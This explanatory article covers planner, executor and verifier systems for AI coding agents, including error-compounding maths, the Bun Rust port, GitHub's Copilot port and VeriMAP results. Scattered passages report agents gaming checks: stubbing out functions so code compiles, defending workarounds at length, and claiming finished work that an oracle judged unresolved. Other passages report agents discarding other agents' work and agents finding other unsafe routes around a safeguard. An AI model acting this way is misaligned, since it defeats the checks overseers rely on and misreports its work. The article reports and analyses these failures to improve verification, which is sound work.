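# Planner and verifier systems for AI agents in coding and IT operations

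## How planner and verifier systems work, and how errors add up

In an AI agent, a large language model (LLM) chooses an action, takes it through a tool such as a code editor or a command line, and reads the result before choosing again. A planner and verifier system splits that work into roles. The planner breaks a goal into smaller tasks and revises them when work fails, the executor carries them out, and the verifier accepts or rejects the results. Engineers use these systems mainly for writing software and for IT operations, which involves keeping live services running and restoring them when they fail.

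A single language model can fill all three roles under different instructions, a planner can send tasks to dozens of executors at once, and the verifier is often an ordinary program with no model in it. Executors also appear in the literature as workers, generators or coding agents, and verifiers as evaluators or judges. The roles are split because a long job offers many chances to go wrong, and a mistake does far less damage if it is caught before later steps build on it.

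### One bug fix through the loop

Suppose an online shop lists a customer's past orders, twenty to a page. A customer with 41 orders reports that the oldest one never appears. The code divides the number of orders by twenty and rounds down, so it creates only two pages and leaves out the oldest order.

The planner reads the report and the code and draws up three tasks: write a test that checks that 41 orders give three pages, correct the calculation, and run all the shop's tests. The executor writes the new test and runs it on the old code. The test fails, as it should, because a test that passed before the fix couldn't be used to show that the fix worked. The executor then changes the calculation to add one to the rounded-down result, so 41 orders now give three pages.

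The test harness, a set of programs that automatically builds and runs the software and reports whether it passes its tests, then checks the new code. An older test now fails because 40 orders should fill exactly two pages, but the new code gives them three. The harness returns the name of the failed test with the expected and actual numbers. The executor uses this message to try again, rounding up instead of adding one, which satisfies both tests.

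A third test still fails. It checks that the order history customers can download has as many pages as the one on the website. The download uses its own copy of the old calculation, in a file outside the executor's task. Two more attempts fail, and any further attempts would too, because the executor isn't allowed to change that file. A well-built system therefore limits the number of attempts and then replans. The planner receives the record of the failures and writes a new task, in which the website and the download both call one shared function. The executor makes that change and every test passes.

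Suppose the report had also complained about what customers with no orders see. The code, the tests and the report don't specify whether the shop should show them one empty page or none, and more attempts or plans won't settle it. The system should then hand the work over to a person, along with the question and the record so far. In most companies a person also sees the successful fix as a pull request, a proposed code change that goes through checks and review before anyone merges it into the shared code.

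To be trustworthy, the loop has to record what each verdict applies to. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) ties each verdict to the exact version of the code, the verifier version and the environment of the run. A rejected candidate goes back for correction and returns under a new identity. Otherwise, a pass for the second attempt could be wrongly applied to the third.

### Checks by program and checks by model

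Some checks are programs. A compiler translates source code into a form the machine can run and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. A type checker confirms that each function receives the kind of data it expects, such as a number rather than text. A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the output with the correct one. These checks use few resources and nearly always give the same result when repeated, and the executor can't sway them with a persuasive explanation. Software has many such checks, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* lists programming among the areas where correctness is easy to verify automatically. A large example is the rewrite of the Bun project in Rust, which was checked against an existing test suite.

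Their weakness is that they cover only what somebody wrote down. Every check relies on an oracle, the source of truth it uses to decide whether a result is right. For the order pages, the oracle was the number three, which the planner worked out from a customer's complaint. If the planner had misread the complaint, the test would have consistently enforced that mistake. Jarmak therefore separates two questions about any verifier: whether it ran properly on the code in question, and whether its oracle can tell acceptable behaviour from unacceptable. A crash or a stale copy of the code is a problem of the first kind, and a thin test suite is a problem of the second.

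Without an external oracle, the system has only the executor's report that the work is finished, and that report is unreliable. Jarmak reports 1,750 runs covering 50 tasks and four models. One model submitted work in all its trials, but an external oracle judged only 44% of them resolved.

Other checks use a model as the judge. The model reads the change and the instructions, then returns a verdict, often with a written critique that the executor can use. A model can judge things nobody has written a test for, such as whether the change does what the customer asked or whether the next programmer will understand it. It can also judge a plan before any work starts, but *GNNVerifier* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models that check plans tend to mistake fluent descriptions for correct ones and miss faults between steps. In one of its examples, every step of a plan reads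 well by itself, but the plan produces two images, a poster and a chart, and feeds each into the tool meant for the other.

Hao and colleagues address this by turning the plan into a graph, with a node for each step and an arrow wherever one step follows from or depends on another. They train a small neural network on correct plans that they deliberately damaged by swapping in a wrong tool or deleting a step. The network scores the whole plan and marks the risky nodes and arrows, and a language model then edits only those places. The method beat the best earlier one by about 16% in relative terms on their measure of whole-plan quality, but by only about 2% on the measure for single steps. This fits their diagnosis that the problem lies in the connections between steps.

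Every verifier can make two kinds of error. A false accept is a wrong result that the verifier accepts. The executor's first fix would have been a false accept if the shop had lacked both its test for 40 orders and its test of the download. A false reject is a correct result that the verifier rejects, for example because a test times out on a slow machine. The false-accept rate e is the share of wrong results that the verifier accepts, and the false-reject rate f is the share of correct results that it rejects.

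A single accuracy figure can hide a high false-accept rate, the share of bad work that a verifier passes. In an example from Jarmak, two graders each judge the same 100 pieces of work. Both pass 85, both fail 5, and they disagree on the other 10, five each way, so they agree 90% of the time. But if the first grader is always right, 10 pieces are bad and the second grader passes 5 of them, a false-accept rate of 50%. Agreement is high mainly because 85 of the pieces are good and both graders pass them.

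Outside checkers are older than language models. Classical planning, a branch of AI research, describes a problem as a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, each with preconditions and effects. A plan validator steps through a proposed plan and confirms that each action's preconditions hold when it is taken and that the final state meets the goal. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed pairing language models with such checkers. The model generates a candidate plan, a bank of outside critics tests it, and their criticisms go back to the model for the next candidate. The researchers proposed this because the models of the day planned poorly. In their tests, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans would run without error and reach the goal. GPT-4 was also a poor verifier. On puzzles that ask for a colouring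 of a network in which no two linked points match, a loop of self-criticism did worse than a single attempt because the model rejected correct colourings it had already found. Current models plan far better than GPT-4 did, but engineers still use the loop with outside critics.

Kambhampati and colleagues point out that if the outside critics are sound, meaning that they never pass a wrong plan, then every plan that leaves the loop is right, however strong or weak the generator is. A weak generator only wastes time or fails to find a solution. But a critic is sound only relative to the problem description it works from. Someone has to write that description, and if it is wrong, even a flawless critic will approve plans for the wrong problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which language models translated plain-language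 requirements into PDDL, the standard formal language of classical planning. Between 24.8% and 34.2% of the translations kept the meaning.

### How errors add up

Suppose a job has n steps, all of which must be right, and the executor gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The job then succeeds with probability p^n. An executor that gets each step right 99% of the time completes ten steps without error about 90% of the time, a hundred steps about 37% of the time, and a thousand steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

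Now put a verifier after each step, and let the executor retry until the verifier accepts. Any single attempt has four possible outcomes. It is right and accepted with probability p(1-f), or wrong and accepted with probability (1-p)e; otherwise it is right and rejected, or wrong and rejected. The two kinds of rejected attempt go round again under the same odds, so they drop out of the final account. An accepted step is therefore right with probability

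p(1-f) / (p(1-f) + (1-p)e)

The formula is easier to understand as odds. Without a verifier, the odds that a step is right are p to 1-p, or 99 to 1 in the example. The verifier multiplies these odds by (1-f)/e. If it passes one wrong result in ten and never rejects a right one, the odds rise tenfold to 990 to 1, and all hundred steps succeed about 90% of the time. If it passes right and wrong results equally often, the factor is one, so the verifier adds delay without improving the odds.

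The table applies the formula to a few cases. The last column is the average number of attempts that each accepted step takes.

| p | e | f | Accepted step is right | 100 steps all right | Attempts per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | no verifier | no verifier | 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0 | 99.90% | 90% | 1.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 99.87% | 88% | 1.26 |
| 0.90 | 0.1 | 0 | 98.90% | 33% | 1.10 |
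| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0 | 99.89% | 89% | 1.11 |

False rejects have little effect on accuracy. A verifier that rejects a fifth of correct work lowers the chance of success over a hundred steps by only two percentage points, though it raises the number of attempts by a quarter. False accepts matter far more. If an executor errs ten times as often, the verifier's false accept rate must fall to about a tenth to keep the same chance of success. The rates in the table are illustrative, but measured rates are available for VeriMAP, a system whose planner writes the checks.

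More retries don't reduce the remaining error, because the system retries only after a rejection. When the verifier accepts a wrong result, the loop ends and the system moves on to the next step without any sign that something is wrong. Raising the limit from three attempts to thirty makes it more likely that the verifier will eventually accept something, but the share of accepted results that are wrong still depends only on p, e and f. To lower that share, the builder has to improve the executor, improve the verifier, or add another check that catches different mistakes, since running the same tests twice gains nothing. If the second check errs independently of the first, the odds multiply again.

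Retries make matters worse on a step that the executor cannot do at all. If p is zero on that step and e is 0.1, the verifier has a 10% chance of accepting the wrong result on each attempt. The chance that the system accepts a wrong result is 65% within ten attempts, and with no limit on attempts it is certain to accept one. Limiting attempts therefore reduces this risk as well as saving resources. The formula also depends on difficulty being evenly spread across steps. If 99 steps of a job are trivial and one is impossible, the executor is right on 99% of the steps, and the formula gives a 90% chance of getting the whole job right when the true chance is zero.

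A second weak point in the calculation is e, the share of the executor's actual errors that the verifier passes. When both misread the request in the same way, e for that mistake is close to 1. This is likely when one model fills both roles, or when the executor writes the tests for its own code. If half of the executor's errors come from misunderstandings that the verifier shares, and the verifier catches nine in ten of the rest, the average e is 0.55 instead of 0.1. For an executor with p = 0.99, the chance of a hundred correct steps then falls from 90% to about 57%. Measuring e on randomly planted errors would miss the shared misunderstandings and give the 90% figure.

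Attempts at the same step are also not independent. Feedback can make a second attempt better than the first, as the message about 40 orders did in the shop, and then the formula is too pessimistic. But feedback can also steer the executor towards errors the verifier misses. Dantas and colleagues describe one study of agents that carry out transactions through tools, in which a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Nobody has yet replicated this result, but the mechanism is plausible, so the false-accept rate may be higher on a fifth attempt than on the first.

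### A million steps without an error

Repetition can take the place of a verifier where none exists. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of small agents that solved the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D - 1 moves, so the experiment's 20 disks needed 1,048,575. In earlier experiments by other researchers, leading models reliably solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

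Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a fresh agent, which saw only the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the resulting position. Several agents answered the same question independently, and the system adopted the first answer to lead every other by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to a single rival, the winner is right with probability

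1 / (1 + ((1-p)/p)^k)

Voting until one answer leads by k votes raises the odds of a correct answer to the power k. An agent that is right 99% of the time has odds of 99 to 1. A lead of three votes raises these to about 970,000 to 1, which gives only about a one-in-three chance of completing a million steps without an error. A lead of four raises them to 96 million to 1, and the chance to 99%. Each extra vote in the lead multiplies the odds by 99, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

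The experiment used gpt-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model without extended reasoning, which made an error roughly once in a thousand moves when its answers were of ordinary length. A lead of three votes was enough, and the run contained no errors. The system also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). Past about 700 tokens, the share of right answers dropped to around 90%, and Meyerson and colleagues took length as a sign that the agent's reasoning had gone wrong. The discards helped mainly by removing cases where two agents made a mistake on the same move, which voting cannot correct, and did little to lower the average error rate. Some shared errors remained, and one move took 18 rounds to settle.

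This task was unusually easy to split. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the system had nothing to plan. The position of 20 disks fits in a few lines, and an agent needs to know nothing else about earlier moves. All the moves are of one kind, and the error rate stayed level as the number of disks grew. Each move also has one right answer under the given strategy, so a program can count votes by looking for exact matches. Two correct fixes for the shop's page count, by contrast, might share hardly any code. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish executing a known strategy from having the insight to find one, and they leave tasks whose steps vary in kind, difficulty and number for future work.

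Meyerson and colleagues grant that a short program solves the puzzle perfectly, but say the puzzle is a good test of whether reliability can grow with length. The result is convincing on that narrower question. It also implies that planners have to keep the pieces small where votes are the only check. Under the paper's assumptions, the cost of voting rises exponentially with the number of steps in each piece, because long strings of decisions rarely match from one agent to the next.

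### How long models work unaided

How finely a planner must divide a job depends on how much the executor can do alone. The usual measure is the time horizon from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability. At 50% reliability, the level METR uses for its main figure, the best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put this horizon at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

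METR's trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR estimates how long a task takes humans by averaging the successful attempts. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to account for failed attempts and variation between people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human timings were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another. In that case, the true value of the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

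A model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% still fails half its attempts at tasks of that length, which is far too many for a step in a longer plan. If failures occurred at a constant rate per hour of work, as p^n implies, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes. A planner would then have to hand out work in pieces of less than half an hour to make each step dependable.

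But the chance of failure does not rise steadily with the time a task takes a person. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 METR tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. It rose much more from 30 minutes to 5 hours than from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases. METR's tasks are self-contained, and the pieces of a larger job may behave differently. If they behave the same way, a planner that splits a half-hour job into fifteen two-minute pieces creates fifteen chances to fail, each nearly as large as the original one, and splitting the job helps only if a verifier checks each piece as it is completed.

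## Rewriting Bun in Rust against an existing test suite

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude to translate Bun, a program he created, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The agents translated its 535,496 lines of Zig in small pieces, with checks on each piece, in 11 days. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, installs packages, bundles code for release and runs tests, and users download it more than 22 million times a month. Sumner (2026) describes the work in detail in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. He isn't a neutral witness, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he now works there. He also had a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

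He chose Rust to reduce memory errors. Bun mixes Zig, in which programmers must release memory explicitly, with JavaScript, which releases it automatically. Bun's programmers repeatedly forgot to release memory, released it twice, or used it after releasing it. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes and adds most of the release commands itself, so it would serve as an extra verifier.

### Planning the port

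Sumner did most of the planning himself, in conversation with Claude. He asked for a mechanical translation, with Rust code that closely resembled the Zig and changed Bun's behaviour as little as possible. He decided against replacing Bun part by part because that would need temporary code to join the old and new parts.

Sumner and Claude spent about three hours working out how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a porting guide. The guide was about 600 lines long, according to Gergely in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, an issue of a newsletter for software engineers. A second document covered lifetimes, Rust's term for how long a piece of data stays valid. Zig code doesn't state lifetimes, so agents read every field of every data structure, traced how the program used it and proposed a lifetime. Two more agents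 reviewed each proposal, and Sumner read the result.

He then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two reviewers compared it with the Zig original and the guide, and a fourth agent applied their corrections. This group of four also did most of the later work. The reviewers were also copies of Claude, but each worked in a separate session, could not see the first agent's reasoning, and was told to assume the code was wrong.

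In one case, the new code passed a data channel to a library that closes such channels a moment later. Rust would have freed the channel's memory immediately, so the library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the fault.

The full run went wrong within two minutes because the agents shared one copy of the code, and some ran version-control commands that set aside or discarded the others' unfinished work. A separate copy for every agent would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned those commands and divided 64 agents among four copies. For most later problems, he likewise corrected the instructions that had produced the bad code and left the agents to repair the code itself.

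### From 16,000 compiler errors to a passing suite

The agents translated all the files in about two days, by Gergely's count, but none of the resulting code worked. Sumner wanted to divide the program into about 100 crates, the units that Rust compiles separately. Rust doesn't allow circular dependencies between crates, and the old code had many. Once agents had removed these, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. A script sorted the errors by crate and file, and the 64 agents fixed them in about 12 hours, mostly overnight.

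Some agents got code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty stubs instead of implementing them. Agents also began writing long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and both behaviors stopped within a few hours.

The next step was to run the test suite. Bun's developers had written it in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so it could test the Rust version without being translated. On Linux, its 60,624 tests in 4,174 files made nearly 1.39 million comparisons between actual and expected results. When a test failed, a workflow saved the error message and the stack trace, a list of the functions running at the time. One agent proposed a fix, two reviewed it and a fourth applied it.

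Once most tests passed locally, the agents moved to continuous integration (CI), which automatically built and tested each proposed change on six combinations of operating system and processor. The number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Linux passed the whole suite a day and a half later, and on 14 May all six combinations passed together. An agent can make a failing test go away by removing it, but Sumner checked that the tests had run and reports that none were skipped or deleted.

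*Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of the project's history, counts 6,755 commits, only 88 of which carry the time zone of Sumner's own computer. The median gap between commits was nine seconds, far too short to compile anything, so the agents wrote much of the code well before any program checked it. That delay would be dangerous in a chain of dependent steps, but here each agent worked from the Zig original, so a mistake in one file seldom spoiled the translation of another, and the compiler and tests could still find it days later.

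The work before the merge cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, and says they would never have taken it on. The $165,000 excludes his own time and the years of work behind the test suite.

### Bugs that passed every check

Sumner lists 19 known regressions in the Rust version and says the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, an assertion checks that something the programmer expects is true. In Zig, the code inside Bun's assertions runs in every version of the program, but the Rust form that the agents chose is left out of the version users receive, along with everything inside it. One of Bun's assertions contained a step needed to refresh a web page during development, so the refresh worked in the developers'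 test build but failed for some users.

Another regression occurred when text stored in two-byte units had an odd number of bytes. The Zig code ignored the last byte, but the Rust code crashed. In a third regression, an agent left a placeholder where a calculated number belonged. This cut the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached the lower limit.

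All of these errors were false accepts by the whole chain of checks, which included two reviewers and more than a million comparisons. The reviewers were the same model as the first agent, so they may have misread Rust in the same ways. The tests could have caught such an error only if they exercised the affected behaviour in the affected build.

The count of 19 includes only bugs found by July. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had used the new Bun since 17 June, and Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, found its version number in his own installation of Claude Code. But he noted that on 19 July ordinary Bun users could still get it only as a preview. After the merge, the team also ran 11 rounds of security review and fed the program's parsers (the parts that read code and data files) 100 billion generated inputs, which led to about 15 more proposed fixes. The new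 version also fixes 128 reproducible bugs in the old one.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, thinks the tests were too weak for the rewrite. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he asks why a suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be sufficient for a million lines of unreviewed Rust. He argues that projects remove bugs mainly by spending engineering time on them, and that Bun had failed to do this. He also disputes Sumner's statement that the team was already testing the Zig version with generated inputs, saying the team told him otherwise.

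Sumner published his account the day before, so it isn't a reply to Kelley, but it does address review. He writes that two agents reviewed every line, and that he himself checked their work and read a lot of the Rust alongside the Zig. *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends Sumner on similar grounds, citing the guide, the trial run and the successive stages of testing.

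Kelley is right that old bugs reveal gaps in the suite, and the port could introduce new bugs in those same gaps, which it did at least 19 times. But the suite was needed to check that the new program did what the old one did, which is easier than finding every bug in Bun. The Rust compiler prevented many of the memory errors that the tests had missed.

### GitHub's port in 128 parts

GitHub took a slower route when it moved its Copilot runtime, the software that runs sessions, tools and model calls for its Copilot agents, from TypeScript to Rust. Stephen Toub, an engineer at GitHub's parent company, Microsoft, led the work. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) says that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. In *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, Engineer's Codex (2026) reports that the AI cost about $120,000 and the work took three weeks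 of Toub's time. It also reports his estimate that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Original language | Zig | TypeScript |
| New Rust code | about 1,009,000 added lines | more than 800,000 lines |
| Duration | 11 days | about 14.5 weeks |
| AI bill | about $165,000 | about $120,000 |
| Merged as | one pull request | 128 pull requests |

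The AI cost per new line was nearly the same, about 16 cents for Bun and at most 15 for Copilot. The projects differed in duration largely because the two teams introduced the code differently. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) explains that GitHub connected the new Rust parts to the remaining old code so that both could run in one program. GitHub's engineers replaced one component per pull request and shipped 135 releases during the migration, while colleagues kept adding features.

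GitHub had to build the temporary connections that Sumner avoided. But real users were running each part before the next one arrived, and engineers could remove a faulty part and keep the rest. According to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026), Toub's colleagues reviewed the work, but no one read all 800,000 lines.

### Why rewrites suit planner and verifier systems

In a rewrite, the old program already shows what the new one should do, so nobody has to work out the right answer for each test by hand. In February 2026, Willison reported on a port of parts of a JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust, about 25,000 lines in two weeks. The developer required byte-for-byte identical output from the two versions, which meant any input could serve as a test. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a Claude Code add-on that runs both programs on the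 same inputs, allows small differences in decimal results, and plants deliberate faults in the code to see whether the tests detect them.

When an old program is the standard for checking a port, its mistakes count as correct behaviour. The agents copied an error from the Zig code that let the program write just past the end of a list. The error did no visible harm until the port lowered the limit on file names, and then Bun crashed.

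Checks also have to be fast, light on computing resources and repeatable if agents are to run them thousands of times. The compiler met this condition easily, but the tests met it less well, since some took more than a minute, one started about 10,000 processes, and the machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times. An overloaded machine can also cause checks to reject correct code.

Most failures pointed to a place in the code. A compiler error gives a file and line, and a stack trace lists the functions involved, so a script could hand each failure to an agent without a person diagnosing it first. The failed page refresh was harder to trace, because it appeared only in the released build and the error message didn't mention the assertion that had caused it.

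The work was also easy to divide among agents, but only after preparation. Each of the 1,448 files could be a separate task because the two guides had already settled questions on which agents would otherwise have disagreed. The code with circular dependencies did not fit into separate files, so Sumner had to run one workflow to decide where it belonged and another to move it.

Mistakes were easy to undo while the new code stayed on its own branch, a separate line of development that users never receive. Sumner could throw away a bad attempt and lose only some computing time. Even the merge on 14 May did not release the code to users. This protection ended in June, when Claude Code began using the new version. After that, developers could still withdraw a mistake, but they could not prevent its effects on users who had already encountered it.

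Even with these properties, a rewrite still needs an expert. Gergely adds three conditions for repeating Bun's result: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough test suite, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well the rewrite will work. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and correcting their instructions, which few people could have done for a program this complex.

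### What the old program cannot settle

The most obvious gap is behaviour that no test covers. Engineer's Codex points out that agents tend to miss this kind of hidden behaviour in old systems. In long-lived systems, some of it isn't in the code at all. Osmani (2026), in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, describes older systems in which other teams depend on undocumented behaviour. Comparing the original program and the rewrite on more inputs helps only if someone thinks to include inputs that expose such behaviour.

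Speed and memory use need their own measurements, because two programs can give identical answers while differing greatly in both. In Sumner's benchmarks, the new Bun was 2% to 5% faster. After 2,000 builds of the same project in one process, it used 609 megabytes of memory, compared with 6,745 for the old version. Kelley objects that the speed came from an optimisation across language boundaries that Zig also supports, and that the work to shrink the program's size could have been done without a rewrite. The measurements show that the new version is faster and uses less memory, but they can't separate the effect of Rust from the effect of the attention Bun received during the rewrite.

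Agents also seem to be worse at speeding up code than at cleaning it up. Microsoft's .NET team used a Copilot agent on the .NET runtime for ten months. According to daily.dev's summary of the results, the agent succeeded in 84.7% of cleanup and removal tasks but only 54.5% of performance tasks.

Tests also don't measure readability. Sumner says the new code feels familiar to his team because it follows the Zig so closely. That also makes it unusual Rust. About 4% of it is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer is responsible for some of the guarantees the compiler normally provides, and he plans to reduce that share over time. A commenter in the Zig forum thread *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* argues that $165,000 therefore doesn't cover a finished rewrite, since the team must still pay to turn the result into ordinary Rust. That seems fair, though Sumner never presented the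 port as the code's final form. Kelley also notes that Sumner gives no figures for compile time, which affects every later change. Kelley's own compiler, about as large as the old Bun, builds from scratch in 16 seconds.

New features can't be checked against an old program. In *From Translation to Superset*, Wang and Sengupta (2026) began by translating a coding agent from 648,000 lines of Rust to 41,000 lines of Python, and used public benchmarks for coding agents to guide its improvement. A benchmark can show that a program does better than the original, but it gives much less information about any particular function than a matching output does.

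At OpenAI, three engineers used Codex agents to build a product from an empty repository, with no existing program to port. They produced about a million lines of code in five months, through roughly 1,500 pull requests. The Bun port added about as much code in 11 days, but in the OpenAI project people also had to decide what the product should do. When no old program can supply the expected results, someone has to write the checks as well as the code. In VeriMAP, the planner writes the checks.

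## VeriMAP, a planner that writes the checks

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriMAP, a research system designed to address failures when one agent hands work to another. An agent may return plain text where the next one needs structured data, or summarise every paragraph when the plan calls for only the main claim. Such a result can look fine by itself, so the verifier has to check it against what the rest of the plan needs.

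The planner produces a directed acyclic graph of subtasks, with an arrow from each subtask to those that use its result and no loops. Each subtask has an instruction, inputs, outputs and checks. Every input and output has a unique name within the plan, so a later subtask can refer to the exact value it needs. The checks are either short Python programs, which stop with an error if a condition is false, or plain-language criteria for a model to apply. The planner has no access to the tests that the benchmark uses to grade the final answer.

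A coordinating program then works through the graph. The executor's prompt includes its own instruction and inputs but not the overall goal or the checks. (In Anthropic's application builder, by contrast, the agents agree on acceptance criteria beforehand.) The verifier runs all the checks on the executor's output, and the subtask fails if any check fails. After a failure, the executor gets the Python error or the model's explanation and tries again, up to three attempts in all.

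After a third failure, the planner writes a new plan. It receives the old plan and the inputs and outputs of the failed subtask and of the two generations of subtasks before it. Work restarts from the beginning of the new plan, even if some earlier results had passed. The system stops after five rounds. If every plan has three subtasks, a task could therefore take up to 45 attempts, each with up to 20 steps of reasoning and tool use.

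### A small coding task

Suppose the task is to write a function that reads the lines of a server log and returns the three most frequent error codes, with tied codes in alphabetical order. The planner creates three subtasks. The first produces `find_codes`, a function that extracts the codes from the lines. The second produces `rank_codes`, which picks the top three from a list of codes. The third takes both functions by name and combines them into `top_errors`.

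For the second subtask, the planner writes a Python check that the function returns E2, E7, E5 when given the codes E7, E2, E7, E2, E5. The executor uses Python's built-in counter, which lists tied codes in the order they first appear, so its function returns E7, E2, E5. The check fails, and the error message shows both lists. On the second attempt, the executor sorts tied codes alphabetically, and the check passes. For the third subtask, the planner might add a plain-language check that the function's description covers how it handles ties.

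Suppose the planner had mistakenly written E7, E2, E5 as the expected answer. A correct function would fail. The executor might fail three times and trigger a new plan, or it might change correct code to match the wrong answer.

### Scores and costs

Xu and colleagues tested VeriMAP on five benchmarks. HumanEval involves writing short Python functions, and BigCodeBench-Hard has harder programming tasks that use many software libraries. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, Olympiads contains competition mathematics problems, and MultiHopRAG contains questions that require information from several news articles.

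In the main experiment, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 was the planner. The executor was gpt-4o-mini, which cost about a thirteenth as much per token and also applied the plain-language checks. The researchers compared VeriMAP with each model working alone, planning without verification, and planning with a generic verifier. The generic verifier, gpt-4o-mini with tools, judged each result against the subtask's instruction. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

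| System | HumanEval | BigCodeBench-Hard | GSM8K | Olympiads | MultiHopRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini alone | 81.10 | 27.03 | 90.00 | 25.00 | 61.20 |
| gpt-4.1 alone | 90.24 | 36.49 | 91.80 | 40.80 | 68.40 |
| Plan, no verifier | 78.88 | 28.38 | 57.20 | 21.40 | 67.00 |
| Plan, generic verifier | 88.96 | 28.38 | 87.00 | 29.00 | 77.60 |
| VeriMAP | 93.92 | 40.54 | 93.60 | 41.20 | 78.20 |

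VeriMAP came first on all five, but some of its leads were small. Of the 74 tasks in the BigCodeBench-Hard test set, VeriMAP solved 30, gpt-4.1 alone solved 27, and planning without verification solved 21. A lead of three tasks could easily be chance. In the first version of the paper, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) described all results as averages of three runs. The published version omits that sentence, and every BigCodeBench-Hard score in it equals a whole number of tasks, which would be unlikely if they were all averages.

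Stronger planners didn't widen VeriMAP's lead over a single agent on this benchmark. With OpenAI's o3 as the planner, VeriMAP again solved 30 tasks, while o3 alone solved 29. On HumanEval, o3 alone scored 95.45% and VeriMAP scored 89.04%. Xu and colleagues suggest that when a model already does very well on a benchmark, writing a good plan may be harder than solving the problem. VeriMAP's executor was still gpt-4o-mini in these tests, so the results also show how well a weak model can perform with a good plan.

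VeriMAP generally cost more than a single agent, on the order of a tenth of a cent more per task. Executors accounted for most of the cost, followed by verifiers and then the planner. Writing checks made the planner more expensive but made verification cheaper on the coding benchmarks, because running a Python check doesn't require a model.

Checking every subtask may also be unnecessary. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports a preliminary study on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Its verifier compares possible next actions while an agent works. The agent solved 76.6% of the issues at 1.29 times the baseline cost when the verifier ran at 4% of steps, and 76.0% at 2.32 times the baseline cost when it ran at every step.

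### How often the checks were wrong

Xu and colleagues also counted wrong verdicts. The next table gives their figures for the two coding benchmarks and Olympiads, in percent.

| Benchmark | Generic verifier, false accepts | Generic verifier, false rejects | VeriMAP, false accepts | VeriMAP, false rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 13.51 | 0.68 | 2.14 | 18.57 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 71.62 | 0.00 | 22.97 | 21.62 |
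| Olympiads | 65.40 | 1.40 | 55.40 | 1.00 |

These figures are shares of all tasks, so they differ from the false-accept and false-reject rates that determine how errors add up. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the system with the generic verifier solved 21 of 74 tasks and got 53 wrong. The 71.62% figure matches 53 out of 74, and no whole number out of 53 gives that percentage. The generic verifier therefore seems to have passed every solution, right or wrong, which made its final verdict worthless.

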